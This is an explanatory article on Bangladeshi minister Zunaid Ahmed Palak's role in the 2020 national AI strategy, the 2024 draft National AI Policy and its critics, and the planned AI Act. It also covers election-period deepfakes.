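# Zunaid Ahmed Palak and Bangladesh's Draft National AI Policy

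## Palak's ministry, the 2020 AI strategy and Smart Bangladesh, 2009 to 2023

Zunaid Ahmed Palak is a Bangladeshi lawyer and politician who headed the government's Information and Communication Technology (ICT) Division from January 2014 until Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina's government fell in August 2024. Under him, the division wrote the country's first national AI strategy, dated March 2020, and a draft National AI Policy in 2024. He was the minister responsible for both, and he often explained the government's plans for AI to investors, foreign officials and the Bangladeshi press.

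According to *Zunaid Ahmed Palak*, a short World Economic Forum biography, Palak practised law in the Supreme Court and entered politics in 1998 through student issues. He won the Natore-3 seat in parliament for Hasina's Awami League in the 2008 election and took it up in January 2009. Startup Bangladesh, the state venture capital company, lists him as a member of the parliamentary committee on the ICT ministry from 2009 to 2013. Hasina made him a state minister in January 2014, when he was 33.

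Sources differ on which portfolio Palak held. The Ministry of Posts, Telecommunications and Information Technology has two divisions, one for posts and telecommunications and one for ICT. Official biographies tend to give Palak the whole ministry from 2014, but press reports from the time describe a narrower role. In January 2019 TechWorld BD reported that he was returning as state minister for the ICT Division only. A reshuffle that May confined the full minister, Mustafa Jabbar, to posts and telecommunications and left Palak to run the ICT Division "singlehandedly", in the words of The Financial Express' *ICT Division now under Palak* (2019). Palak took on posts and telecommunications in late November 2023. Jabbar, a technocrat minister rather than an elected member of parliament, resigned on 19 November, and a cabinet circular then gave Palak the vacant division as an extra duty, according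 to The Daily Star's *PM to take charge of Science Ministry; Palak to head Posts and Telecom*.

A state minister in Bangladesh ranks below a full minister and either assists one or runs a division without one, as Palak did from May 2019. The ICT Division could write strategies, organise training, set up laboratories, build online services and back start-ups, but it needed other ministries for laws and budgets.

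Most of its work fell under Digital Bangladesh, the programme to digitise public services and build an IT industry that Hasina had announced in December 2008. In *Minister for ICT hails Bangladesh's approach to Industry 4.0*, an interview from about 2020, Palak told the journalist Dettoni that the programme's four pillars were training people, connecting everyone to the internet, moving government online and promoting domestic ICT firms. He said that government websites had grown from 16 to 46,000, that ICT exports had risen from $30 million to $1 billion, and that the sector had gained a million jobs. These are the government's own figures, and some are imprecise. In the AI strategy, for instance, the ICT Division used the same pair of numbers ($26 million in 2008, about $1 billion later) for ICT exports on one page and for the whole ICT market on another. It also put employment in IT software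 and services at a little over 70,000, so Palak's million presumably covered a much wider group.

### The 2020 strategy

The ICT Division's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) presents AI as an "accelerator" for a digitisation drive already ten years old. The 55-page document is written in uneven English, and its opening sentence describes machines performing "psychological errands". The wording is the Division's, not Palak's, and the contents page lists no foreword by him. The strategy quotes Hasina, not Palak, in its summary, and calls her forecast that AI, robotics and big data would become widespread the seed of the paper.

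The strategy names seven priority sectors: public service delivery, manufacturing, agriculture, transport, skills and education, finance and trade, and health. One chapter gives the number as eight but lists the same seven, and later reviews have repeated the wrong number. The strategy lists possible uses of AI in each sector. For example, farmers might photograph a sick crop to get a diagnosis, health officials might forecast epidemics, and the licensing authority might analyse how an applicant drives. Some uses, such as real-time tracking of crime data and AI-based recruitment, involve the state's power over people, but they are listed with the rest, without separate safeguards.

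Six pillars cut across the sectors:

- research and development
- training and retraining the AI workforce
- data and digital infrastructure
- ethics, data privacy, security and regulation
- funding for AI start-ups
- industrial use of AI

Each pillar has its own table of actions, with a lead body for every stage. The ICT Division leads many stages, but the ministries of planning, labour and law and the national statistics bureau lead others, so Palak could not have carried out the plan through the ICT Division alone.

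A summary roadmap covers 2020 to 2024. It begins with an AI task force and a choice of priorities, moves through retraining, a venture fund, research and pilot projects, and ends with a trained workforce, an innovation hub and a settled legal framework. The tables for the separate pillars use overlapping years, and most run on to 2024–2025. The Bangladesh Computer Council's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence of Bangladesh* (2023) is evidently an earlier draft despite the year on the file, since it is labelled "version 3.0", has nearly the same text and starts its roadmap in 2019. Critics who worked from that draft cite deadlines a year or so earlier.

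The strategy set two numerical targets for the government to meet within five years: to fund and accelerate 1,000 AI start-ups, and to train an initial 50,000 people in emerging technologies. By the strategy's count, Bangladesh had about 1,000 digital start-ups of every kind at the end of 2018, so the first target amounted to matching that total with AI companies alone. The strategy does not give a source for the money. It lists a national AI budget as something the country still needed, although an annex compares other governments' commitments, from under $25 million in Australia to nearly $2 billion in South Korea.

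The 2020 AI strategy's most closely argued passages are on job loss. The strategy conceded that automation would cut jobs, and warned that populous countries with mostly low-skilled workers "might find it difficult to survive". Bangladeshi manufacturers imported their equipment and added local labour, and an import duty of only 1% gave little reason to build machines in Bangladesh, which the strategy called very harmful. It argued that equipment would cost less if Bangladeshi engineers built it, and that industry would then expand faster and employ the workers displaced by automation. It also used an argument from the consultancy PwC that firms that save money with AI lower their prices, so customers can buy more and firms hire people to meet the demand. It cited the World Economic Forum's forecast of 133 million new roles against 75 million lost by 2022. For those who still lost their jobs,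 it suggested apprenticeships, free or subsidised training and small loans to start a business.

The Forum's forecast was international, so it cannot show that a displaced machine operator in Bangladesh would get one of the new roles. The argument about machinery does concern Bangladesh, but it relies on an industry the country had yet to build, with no guarantee that the industry would grow as fast as automation spread.

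The 2020 strategy gives AI safety one sentence, in a chapter on challenges. It defines safety roughly as the ethics needed to avoid accidents and "unintended and harmful behavior" from badly designed systems, and proposes no measure to go with the definition. Elsewhere the strategy promises ethics guidelines that would cover safety, fairness, cyber security and transparency. The brevity is odd because an earlier passage on types of AI, which the safety entry does not address, says that AI "may become intellectually superior to humans in every way" in the near future and might work without people, perhaps on the instructions of another AI.

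The plans were more definite on privacy. The table for the ethics pillar listed a data-sharing policy, a law on data ethics and privacy, a policy on AI security, and a guideline on the "right to explanation", meaning a person's right to learn why an automated system reached a decision. The strategy argued that machine learning makes decisions hard to reconstruct and that there were no clear rules on who was responsible when one went wrong. It cited the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as a possible solution and called for the right to apply in every process. That is a very broad aim for a guideline, which would bind nobody unless the privacy law gave it force, and the strategy did not specify whether the law would do so.

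### What Palak said about AI in 2019 and 2020

Palak's remarks from these years are mostly about opportunity. At the India Economic Summit in New Delhi in 2019, he told a panel that AI offered many ways to work for humanity, that his division had a preliminary draft of the strategy, and that AI would soon be part of the school curriculum, according to the news agency UNB. That October he urged people in the field to use AI to raise living standards, as reported in the first sentence of The Independent's *Positive impacts of AI* (2019). The rest of that commentary, including its discussion of accountable and unbiased AI, is the newspaper's opinion.

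He came closest to addressing the strategy's hard question in the interview with Dettoni, who asked how a country that had grown on garment-making would cope with automation. Palak replied that Bangladesh was going after the ICT market. He talked about apps and games, retraining the country's freelancers, 8,000 digital laboratories with another 10,000 planned for schools, and centres of excellence in AI and big data. He was confident that the country could adapt, and said it would like to lead the Fourth Industrial Revolution within 20 years. Much of his answer concerned students and programmers, but he offered nothing specific for mid-career garment workers, for whom the strategy had at least proposed loans and training.

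His most concrete AI project concerned the Bangla language. In 2020 he said his division was developing 40 AI tools and services for release by 2021, according to Fintech BD's *Country to launch AI online services tools by 2021*. They included text-to-speech, spelling correction, machine translation between Bangla and ten other languages, screen readers for people with disabilities and a keyboard for minority languages. He also mentioned sentiment and emotion analysis of social networks, though the report gives no details of its intended users or purpose.

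### What became of the strategy

The ICT Division's strategy was dated March 2020 but made little impression at first. In the 2020 Government AI Readiness Index, produced by the consultancy Oxford Insights and Canada's International Development Research Centre, Bangladesh fell 20 places to 123rd out of 172 countries. It scored zero for "Vision" because, as far as the assessors could tell, it had no national AI strategy, according to The Business Standard's *Bangladesh less prepared for AI in public services* (2020). Sumon Ahmed Sabir, an industry executive, told the newspaper that the government should sort out its data first and that an AI strategy written at that point might get things wrong.

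The assessors may have overlooked the strategy, or the government may not have issued it in a form they would count. There is some support for the second explanation. Around January 2022, Moinul Zaber, an academic at the United Nations University, described the document on the ICT Division's portal as a draft. Its deadlines for a task force (2019) and for pilot projects (2021) had both passed. He wrote in The Daily Star's *Time to adapt to AI* that a "prolonged web search" had turned up no information on progress. By May 2024, the Dhaka law firm Old Bailey Chambers, in Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2024* (2024), was describing the strategy as adopted, without saying by what act.

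Parts of the plan were put in place. Honda, Ahmed and Ramesh Vasudevan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Education Across Bangladesh*, reviewed the country's policies for Britain's foreign ministry and found a few university AI laboratories, some training for teachers and a National AI Institute dating from 2023. They found little public information about what the laboratories and the institute did, and judged progress on the education measures limited. They also noted that the strategy's training roadmap left out the ministry responsible for primary schools. Their study was a rapid scan with 11 interviews, none of them with the ICT Division, so it may have missed work inside the government. A draft ordinance on personal data was only going out for public consultation in May 2025, five years after the strategy had called for privacy legislation.

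Anil Wasif (2026) gave the bluntest verdict in *Bangladesh’s AI Moment*, a policy column published that January. He wrote that almost none of the strategy's detailed roadmaps materialised, partly because of political disruption but more because no institution was bound to carry them out. He offered no item-by-item tally, and the institute and the laboratories are exceptions, but his explanation fits the document. The strategy's tables support both his description of detailed roadmaps and Honda and colleagues' complaint that it lacked clear steps for implementation. They assign entries such as "Sensitize policy makers" and "Budget allocation" to a stage and a lead body, but include no sum of money and no test of whether the work was finished.

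### Smart Bangladesh 2041

On 12 December 2022, before the AI roadmap reached its last years, Hasina launched Smart Bangladesh 2041 at an event organised by Palak's division, fourteen years to the day after she announced Digital Bangladesh. She promised a developed country by 2041, built on four pillars: smart citizens, a smart economy, smart government and a smart society, as reported in The Financial Express' *PM Hasina unveils vision to build Smart Bangladesh by 2041* (2022). The following May, she said the idea would go into the election manifesto of her party, the Awami League, according to The Business Standard's *Smart Bangladesh*.

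Officials at a2i, the government's digital services programme, set targets for Smart Bangladesh. By 2041, every public service was to be paperless and cashless, and the whole population was to have a high-school education that included digital literacy (a2i, 2023). The programme's *Digital Bangladesh to Smart Bangladesh Comparison* (2024) defines "smart government" as administration that is data-driven, interconnected, automated, transparent and accountable.

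AI was not a separate pillar of Smart Bangladesh. The Daily Star's *Road to Smart Bangladesh* lists it with blockchain, drones and 3D printing among the technologies covered by "smart". But Old Bailey Chambers, a firm that counted 15 thematic areas in the programme, including a "smart judiciary", put AI at the centre of the effort. In both descriptions, AI is a means to goals that the government had chosen for other reasons.

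An early critique, the London School of Economics blog post *Smart Bangladesh what about smart politics and smart thinking* (2023), described the talk around the programme as essentially "techno-centric" and lacking any account of politics. By then the slogan had become a joke online, after a stage collapsed just as someone said "Smart Bangladesh" and the clip spread as GIFs and TikTok parodies.

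At a meeting of business groups, teachers and freelancers on 19 November 2023, Palak promoted Smart Bangladesh by pointing to Digital Bangladesh, which he said everyone had laughed at 14 years earlier and was now real. He said nobody would be left behind this time either, whether they studied in a madrasa or lived in remote mountains. UNB's *No one will lag behind in Smart Bangladesh* (2023) reports that he gave targets for 2025 of 20% for digital skills, 60% for smart devices and 30% for the use of digital services. He also called for a "humane" use of technology, but the report includes no explanation from him of what that would require. The participants had more immediate worries, such as the lack of a payment gateway through which freelancers could collect money from abroad.

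Palak discussed AI more directly with foreign partners. In September 2022, he and the Russian ambassador discussed Russian investment in AI and robotics, and his request for branch campuses of Russian technical universities. A year earlier, he had asked Intel's chairman, Omar Ishrak, to help Bangladesh use AI for cheaper healthcare, and had offered the country's 18,000 community clinics and 8,000 digital centres as a base. UNB reported that Ishrak was willing but said the service would depend on collecting patients' data, writing a standard guideline and connecting people to it.

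## The draft National AI Policy of 2024 and its critics

In early 2024 Palak's ICT Division published a draft National AI Policy for public comment. The 2020 strategy had been a plan of action, while the draft dealt with more basic matters: what the government wanted AI for, which principles should govern it and which institutions would supervise it. Such a policy can guide ministries, but creating offences or fining companies requires a law. Ministers were promising a separate AI Act at the same time.

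The draft's exact publication date is unclear. Campaigners were citing its clause numbers by 3 April, but on 10 July The Daily Star's *Govt drafts AI policy to tap its potential, tackle concerns* reported that the ICT Division had published it "recently". The Division may have posted a revised text in between, or the newspaper may have reported the draft late. The blog Digital Mahbub carries a version with some chapters shortened. Its layout fits the clause numbers that the campaigners cited, but a provision missing from it may still have been in the original.

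### Aims, principles and sectors

The draft's stated vision was to make Bangladesh "a pioneer in AI innovation and adoption" as part of Smart Bangladesh. Five of its six objectives concerned using or building AI: faster economic growth, personalised public services, policymaking based on data, a skilled workforce, and research funded with public and private money. The sixth was an ethical framework, with regulation that upholds human rights.

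The ICT Division then set out six principles for anyone developing or using AI:

- social equity, equality and fairness, including equal access regardless of religion, gender, ethnicity, location, income or disability
- transparency and accountability, so that people can understand how an AI system reached a decision and challenge it
- safety, security and robustness, with continual assessment of risks
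- sustainability, mainly a smaller carbon footprint
- partnership and collaboration, within Bangladesh and abroad
- human-centred AI, which covers the rule of law, human rights and human oversight "where necessary"

The draft lists ten priority sectors. Seven, including public services and health, roughly match those of the 2020 strategy. The other three are new: the environment, scientific research, and "Telecommunication, Data Governance, and Surveillance".

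Most items under the surveillance heading are about infrastructure, such as stronger telecoms networks, national computing power and secure links between public and private data. Under the sixth, however, the state would use AI for "comprehensive threat detection" and to strengthen national security, intelligence and surveillance. Software would analyse surveillance feeds and raise alerts. The seventh would combine data to find early signs of trends "which may have negative implications", but the draft does not specify for whom. A separate section on cities adds "smart surveillance" for public safety.

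Some uses in other sectors could also seriously harm a person if the system were wrong. In the courts, AI would help with scheduling, transcription and translation, but it would also predict case outcomes and offer legal recommendations. Banks would use it for credit scoring, and tax authorities would use it to monitor compliance.

In The Daily Star's *An Overview of Bangladesh National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2024*, a corporate lawyer objected that the policy gave no details on AI in defence and national security. The policy has no separate sector for defence. It mentions national security in its item on surveillance, but sets no rules on who may authorise surveillance or which data the agencies may combine.

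### NAICE and the Advisory Council

The plan's main institution was the National Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence (NAICE), which the ICT Division would set up with other ministries, industry, universities and civil society. The Daily Star described NAICE as independent, but it is unclear how independent it could have been, since the Division was promoting AI and would also create the body that checked it.

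NAICE would coordinate AI projects and track their progress with key performance indicators. It would also evaluate their social, economic and environmental effects so that agencies could adjust the projects. Digital Mahbub's version names no indicators. The choice of indicators would have mattered, because a project can do well on speed and number of users while making many wrong decisions. NAICE would also set up a monitoring committee to oversee ethical conduct in public bodies and private firms, and would audit them regularly for compliance.

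A High-Level National AI Advisory Council would guide projects in each sector and help ministries prioritise them. Accounts differ on the council's relationship to NAICE. According to the condensed text, NAICE would form the council, but according to The Daily Star's July report, the government would. The lawyer's overview puts NAICE under the council's guidance.

An annex listed the council's members. Almost all of them, including the chair and the adviser, represented government bodies, according to *National AI policy formulation* (2024), a joint statement by the anti-corruption group Transparency International Bangladesh and the free-expression organisation Article 19. Mohanty's *AI Governance in South Asia* (2026), by contrast, describes a council drawn from experts, ministries, industry, academia and civil society. Both descriptions could be right if a few outsiders were to sit among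 many officials. The joint statement is more useful because it describes the balance of seats, while Mohanty only lists the groups.

NAICE was also to keep regulation proportionate to risk, to avoid discouraging innovation. For example, a tool that recommends films would face lighter rules than one that advises a judge. Mohanty reads the draft as requiring strict oversight of high-risk systems, such as those affecting public safety or fundamental rights. The condensed text does not list high-risk uses, and someone would have had to draw up a list before a company or ministry could know which rules applied to it.

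The draft policy left much of the detail to a new National Strategy for AI, which the government would revise every two years. The strategy would contain ethics guidelines, rules on keeping and owning data, technical standards and certification, and separate legal frameworks for access to data and for intellectual property in AI models, source code and AI-generated works. Frequent revision makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but the ICT Division had taken four years to get from the first strategy to a draft policy, and there would be no actual rules until the new strategy appeared.

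Each ministry would plan its own AI projects, with a roadmap and time-bound goals. Every public and private university would have an AI research centre. The money would come from ministries' research funding, corporate contributions, tax breaks and investors. The condensed text gives no total amount.

### A worked example: the refused applicant

The draft's section on public services encouraged predictive processes and the pooling of data from several departments. A welfare office that used an AI system of this kind to screen applications for an old-age allowance could wrongly turn down a woman because two government databases held different birth dates for her.

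The ministry in charge would first include the project in its AI plan, and the Advisory Council would help decide its priority. Officials would then assess the risks when buying the system, and document its data and algorithms. The draft also called for valid consent to the use of personal data, although someone who needs an allowance cannot easily refuse.

Once the system was running, NAICE would track its performance indicators, and the monitoring committee and auditors could examine it. Auditors might find that the software often rejected people with mismatched records. That would help later applicants, but the condensed text has no step for reopening the woman's own case after such a finding.

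She could appeal to the transparency principle, under which she should be able to understand and challenge the decision. She might also ask for a human to review it, though the draft required human oversight only "where necessary" and did not specify who would decide that. Mohanty adds that the monitoring committee would investigate complaints, so she could complain to it. But the condensed text gives the committee no deadline and no power to reverse a refusal, and it does not require the office to tell her that software was involved.

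She would probably have had to rely on existing law. Chambers and Partners' legal guide lists the Right to Information Act of 2009 and the constitutional right to the protection of law among the provisions relevant to AI. A request for records or a court case might have worked, but either would have been difficult for an elderly woman applying for an allowance.

### Transparency International Bangladesh and Article 19

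In their joint statement of 3 April 2024, the two organisations welcomed the decision to draft a policy but objected that no group working on citizens' rights or the rule of law had helped draft or review the text. They said the organisers of a discussion of the draft that same day had left such groups out. They also thought the drafters had relied mainly on other countries' experience and had not thought through the effects on people in Bangladesh.

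DigiBanglaTech reported that the ICT Division had invited "the relevant parties" to a meeting the next day. That meeting was about the proposed AI Act. The Business Standard's *Draft by Sept to enact law checking AI misuse* (2024) mentions about 26 participants from industry and academia but doesn't mention any rights groups.

Their second complaint was that human rights and the rule of law were absent from the chapters on priority sectors, implementation and challenges, although they approved of clause 3.6, the human-centred principle. They called this absence "dangerous and unacceptable", according to The Financial Express' *TIB concerned over non-inclusion of civil rights earlier in drafting of AI*. If the wording had not changed since April, the complaint was somewhat overstated, because the chapter on challenges includes respect for fundamental rights, consent to the use of data, and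 measures against bias. The complaint is better supported for the priority sectors, where the government would use AI. In the condensed text, the items on predicting court cases, scoring borrowers and analysing surveillance feeds include no safeguards for the people concerned.

The critics also doubted that a council with officials in nearly every seat could be independent, and they expected it to treat human rights and protecting citizens' data as secondary.

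Their strongest warning was about clause 4.2.6, on surveillance. They called the aim of national security "understandable", but feared that wide monitoring and analysis of citizens' data could produce a "police state". They also argued that such a clause would make surveillance of citizens official. This was a forecast of how agencies would behave, and a policy clause could not by itself give them new legal powers. But the clause set the agencies a goal without limiting how they could pursue it, which was a good enough reason to want it rewritten.

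Versions of the statement differ in what they ask for. In the English text on its website, Transparency International Bangladesh demands a complete redraft that removes any surveillance measures. The Business Standard's *Engage all stakeholders in formulating national policy on AI* contains a milder request for a draft that prioritizes human rights and the rule of law and moves away from surveillance.

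Neither Palak nor the ICT Division seems to have answered these points in public. The closest thing to a reply came at the 4 April meeting, where Law Minister Anisul Huq warned against overregulation and Palak said the future Act would protect citizens from unethical uses of AI. Palak's examples of misuse were deepfakes, and The Business Standard's report includes no comment from either minister on state surveillance.

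### Other criticism, and the case for the draft

The lawyer writing in The Daily Star thought the policy underestimated the risks. It had no significant guidance on organised cybercrime like the 2016 hack in which $81 million was stolen from Bangladesh Bank, the central bank. It also did not explain how Bangladesh would work with other countries against crimes committed with AI. The draft did provide for security audits and incident response, but these protect systems and would not help investigators pursue a thief abroad.

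The lawyer also found little in the draft on how to overcome the country's shortages of skilled staff and infrastructure. Bangladesh scored 0.38 on the International Monetary Fund's index of AI preparedness, compared with 0.44 for Sri Lanka, 0.49 for India and at least 0.7 for developed countries, The Daily Star reported.

In *National AI Policy must address vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence*, published in The Daily Star in 2025, Amio Galib Chowdhury, a graduate student at Texas State University, judged the draft less detailed than the European Union's AI Act and China's regulations, especially on errors and bias. Section 6.1.4 called for preventing prejudice and discrimination but gave no guidance on making training data diverse. He argued that developers train most AI systems on data from richer countries, so a diagnostic tool might work badly for Bangladeshi patients, whose climate,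 diet and genetic make-up its training data barely covered. He wanted the government to supervise the creation of a representative national dataset.

His point about data is good and applies directly to the medical uses the draft promoted. The comparison with the EU is less fair, because the EU's Act is binding law, while the draft was a policy that left its legal framework to a later strategy. Chowdhury acknowledged this but still wanted clearer instructions in the policy. Since the later strategy never appeared, his caution looks justified.

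The barrister Shahed Alam made the fullest case for the draft, in The Daily Star's *We need to act on AI now, not have an act for*. He called it an "excellent template" for using AI in every sector, and said its institutions were well thought through and its sector plans were a good place to start. He was puzzled that the government also wanted an AI Act. He argued that Bangladesh had too little experience with AI to know what to forbid, and that the threat of punishment would scare off developers and burden start-ups that lacked the resources of the global platforms. He pointed out that Britain, Singapore, Japan and Australia had no such law.

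Alam therefore valued the draft partly because it bound nobody, which was also what made it weak in the case of the welfare applicant. His own list of subjects for any AI law or policy includes campaigners' worries such as privacy, surveillance and biased algorithms, but he wanted Bangladesh to gain experience first and legislate later, if at all. That approach is easier to accept for a start-up's chatbot than for a state surveillance system, which citizens cannot opt out of.

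The draft also had some support from researchers. Honda and colleagues cite a 2024 legal analysis by Karmakar for the view that the draft improved on the 2020 strategy, with clearer steps for implementation and more attention to ethics, data governance and international standards. They also report that a draft assessment by UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, found both documents in line with its recommendation on AI ethics but found gaps in Bangladesh's rules on data privacy and security. Honda and colleagues, whose own subject is education, found few details on how the government would carry out its plans in that area. The condensed text's steps for ministries, such as "identifying stakeholders" and "creating a roadmap", are also general enough to suit almost any government project.

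### Draft or adopted policy?

In May 2024, Chambers and Partners' guide said that the government had "adopted" the National AI Policy, but the same sentence said the government was expected to promulgate it soon, and the next sentence called it a draft. The guide also wrongly attributed to the 2020 strategy a list of contents that the 2024 draft set out for a future strategy.

The policy almost certainly remained a draft. Honda and colleagues still listed it as one in October 2025, as did Mohanty in February 2026. Hasan reported in *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services* that the government had never finalised it. NAICE and the Advisory Council were therefore only proposals when Hasina's government fell in August 2024.

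The interim government gave two reasons for replacing the draft with its own in January 2026 that do not fit together well. Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, the official in charge of IT, told Hasan that the 2024 version had focused mainly on infrastructure, while the new one dealt with practical problems of service delivery. But the ICT Division's press release, carried in DigiBanglaTech's *Draft National AI Policy Released for Public Review and Feedback* (2026), described the old policy as "largely service-oriented" and tied to the political agenda of Smart Bangladesh, and presented the new one as laying foundations. The press release's description fits the 2024 text better, since most of its ten sectors are lists of services and uses. The elected government that followed had not finalized a national AI policy by July 2026, when its IT minister, Faqir Mahbub Anam, told a meeting in Shanghai that Bangladesh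 was formulating one, according to The Financial Express (2026).

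## Palak on an AI law, deepfakes and online speech, 2018 to mid-2024

Law Minister Anisul Huq publicly led the work on the promised AI Act, and Palak's ICT Division organised the main consultation, but neither published a text of the Act. The evidence for what Palak wanted comes from a few press reports from March to July 2024 and his record on the laws that already governed online speech.

### From announcement to missed deadline

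Huq said on 13 February 2024 that the government was holding "primary discussions" on an AI law, according to The Business Standard's *Govt mulls law on artificial intelligence*. He was speaking to the Centre for NRB, which represents Bangladeshis living abroad, and promised to consult stakeholders before writing the act.

On 21 March Huq and Palak attended a meeting at the government Secretariat, after which Huq told journalists that a draft would be ready by September. The ministers had discussed an outline, but he would not disclose it because it might change. *Draft of law on AI and its use to be formulated by September* also reports that, when asked what the law would achieve, Huq said "we are yet to know how much control we have" and added that it would protect human rights and benefit people.

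Palak called the decision "very timely". He said Huq had raised the subject with him in February, and he had then consulted the government's information technology adviser and people who had studied AI. They had concluded that Bangladesh could not "bypass" AI if it wanted a smart economy and smart governance by 2041. That is a reason to adopt AI, but it doesn't by itself explain why the country needed a law to restrain it.

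On 4 April, Palak chaired a meeting on the Act at the telecoms regulator's building in Dhaka, where he said the law would reflect four priorities: regulation, innovation, facilitation and collaboration. He said AI could make work "more accurate and efficient", but criminals were already using deepfake voices and videos. According to The Business Standard, he said the Act would protect users from harmful content and help punish wrongdoers, and he wanted the public to know more about the risks. Three of the four priorities promote AI. Palak did not explain how the law would settle conflicts between these and regulation, such as over a voice-cloning tool that is useful to both film studios and fraudsters.

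Huq and Palak probably wanted similarly strict laws, although Huq warned against overregulation that day. In The Financial Express' *Final draft of AI law will be ready by September*, Huq asked for flexibility "in the first stage" but also for the law to be "a little tougher on the controls". He doubted that legislation could keep up with AI. He also wanted the law and the AI policy to match, since neither would be much use if it contradicted the other. Participants from industry and universities asked for an Act compatible with rules in the United States and the European Union.

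Accounts differ on how much of the Act existed by then. UNB reported that stakeholders had discussed initial drafts. The Financial Express quoted Huq as saying that he wanted to hear opinions first and write the draft afterwards, a reversal of the usual order. Barta24 (2024) reported that Palak mentioned an outline and that Huq said they had framed the Act's name. An outline and a name seem more likely than a draft, given what Huq had said two weeks earlier.

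Hasina's government fell in August, and the September deadline passed with no published draft. Other people kept asking for a law under the interim government. In The Business Standard's *Why Bangladesh must legislate AI before it's too late*, cybersecurity graduate Mohammad Jafrin Hossain called for a risk-based AI Act with substantial penalties. In January 2026 Wasif noted that nobody had yet drafted the Act of Parliament that a newly proposed AI oversight committee would require.

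### The technology park

On 4 April, the ministers' main example of a deepfake concerned a government building. The Business Standard described a deepfake video that showed a newly built ICT park as abandoned. In Barta24's report, Palak named the Sheikh Hasina Software Technology Park in Jashore and referred to fake photos. The Financial Express also mentioned photos of the Jashore park but attributed the example to Huq. These are almost certainly versions of one story, and both ministers may have told it. The Jashore park was not new, however, as the prime minister had opened it in December 2017, more than six years earlier.

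None of these reports identifies who examined the images or how they established that AI was involved. The images may well have been fake, but a genuine photograph can also make a six-year-old building look neglected, and the government had an obvious interest in dismissing such a photograph.

Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, a former Meta executive who founded the think tank Tech Global Institute, had described this problem four months earlier. She told the Financial Times that politicians could use the mere possibility of deepfakes to discredit uncomfortable information, which she considered a greater threat than the fakes themselves, and that detection tools were unreliable, especially for languages other than English. The interview appears in *Deepfakes for $24 a month* (Parkin, 2023), an investigation of AI in Bangladesh's election campaign. Her argument does not show that the Jashore images were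 real, but it is a reason to want evidence before anyone is prosecuted on a minister's word that something is fake.

### Deepfakes before the January 2024 election

Palak could have cited stronger examples. Reporters and fact-checkers had described at least six AI-made political fakes from the months before Bangladesh's election on 7 January 2024.

Parkin found that pro-government news outlets and influencers had promoted several of the videos. In September 2023 an online outlet called BD Politico posted a clip in which a newsreader accused American diplomats of interfering in the election. The newsreader was "Edward", a stock avatar from HeyGen, a video generator that cost as little as $24 a month. Another video showed Tarique Rahman, the exiled leader of the opposition Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), suggesting that the party keep quiet about Gaza to avoid displeasing the United States.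 This could have badly damaged him, because many Bangladeshis strongly sympathize with the Palestinians. Meta removed the video from Facebook after the Financial Times asked about it. In a third video, the leader of the BNP's youth wing, Rashed Iqbal Khan, appeared to lie about his age. Toma, writing for the fact-checking group Dismislab, mentions an earlier fabrication about Rumin Farhana, another BNP politician.

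The other two fakes directly targeted voters. In them, two independent women candidates, Abdullah Nahid Nigar in Gaibandha-1 and Beauty Begum in Bogura-2, appeared to announce their withdrawal and ask people to support a rival. Aman (2024), in *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election*, found that the wording was very similar and that the two Facebook pages spreading the videos had opened on the same day. Together, the constituencies had about 720,000 voters. Comments such as "Good news" suggest that some viewers believed the announcements.

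The Nigar video circulated on polling day. Its makers had animated a picture from her Facebook profile, but the lips did not match the words and the voice did not sound like hers, according to Raso, in *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook*. Corrections appeared on her own pages. She won and Begum lost, but neither result shows how many votes the videos changed. The Awami League had no candidate in either seat, so these two cases are weaker evidence of a ruling-party campaign than the attacks on the BNP are.

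Deepfakes were a small part of the false material in circulation. Aman judged AI disinformation "not widespread" and found that old videos, invented quotations and doctored news graphics were far more common. BOOM (2024), another fact-checking organisation, described political deepfakes in Bangladesh as sparse but a warning. The technology then became cheaper and better. Around the 2026 election, Islam counted 576 AI videos from 21 Facebook pages.

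The Diplomat's *Deep Fakes and Disinformation in Bangladesh* (2023) cites anonymous sources who alleged that government agencies, friendly journalists and young technology entrepreneurs were producing disinformation together. Facebook's findings are stronger evidence of government involvement. In December 2018 the company removed nine pages and six accounts that it linked to people associated with the government, and by July 2024 Meta was accusing the ruling party and a think tank of running fake networks, as Global Voices' *Bangladesh* (2024) reported. AFP's fact-check editor in Bangladesh, Qadaruddin Shishir, told The Diplomat that the government and its allies dominated political disinformation, but that opposition groups spread it too. Neither Parkin nor The Diplomat ties Palak to any of the videos.

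No public remark by Palak on deepfakes from before the vote has come to light, at least in English. This proves little about what he thought, and Bangla-language interviews may contain something. Parkin asked the telecoms regulator what it was doing about online misinformation and got no reply. The example in reports of the April meeting is a technology park, although the meeting came three months after deepfakes on Facebook had shown two women candidates withdrawing.

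### Civilisation, ethics and "G Brain"

Palak used more dramatic language on 17 May, at an event in Dhaka for World Telecommunication and Information Society Day. He said that AI would make life easier but would be "a major threat to human civilization", according to Risingbd's *Artificial Intelligence is a big threat to civilization* (2024). He also said the government would make a law to deal with AI's adverse effects. The short report has no explanation of how AI would threaten civilisation, and the rest is about broadband and the history of Digital Bangladesh.

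The May remark is the closest he is recorded as coming to the idea that advanced AI might escape human control, but it would be a stretch to read it as a view on that subject. No statement by him on the idea has surfaced, although his own division's 2020 strategy had touched on it. His other warnings were about people using technology against one another. At a military seminar on cyber threats, he told the audience that he had been the victim of a cyberattack, and he imagined a bloodless war in which "a click could potentially cripple a country's financial or security systems", as reported in The Business Standard's *Awareness a must to tackle future cyber threats*. The attacker in that scenario is a hostile person or state.

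Two weeks later he attended meetings in Geneva held by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations' telecoms agency. He introduced "G Brain", which ITU's *AI Governance Day* describes as a government AI for improving services. He also made his fullest recorded statement on deepfakes. He said that deepfakes and other false information could have dire effects on "social harmony, public safety and the credibility of our institutions" (ITU, *AI for Good Global Summit Snapshot 2024*, 2024), and that countries needed ethical guidelines and regulation to go with advances in AI.

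The three things Palak wanted to protect are all collective. They do not include an individual victim, such as a candidate impersonated in a deepfake, unless public safety covers her. One quotation chosen for a conference brochure is too little evidence to establish his values, but its emphasis matches the Jashore example, in which the harm was to a state project.

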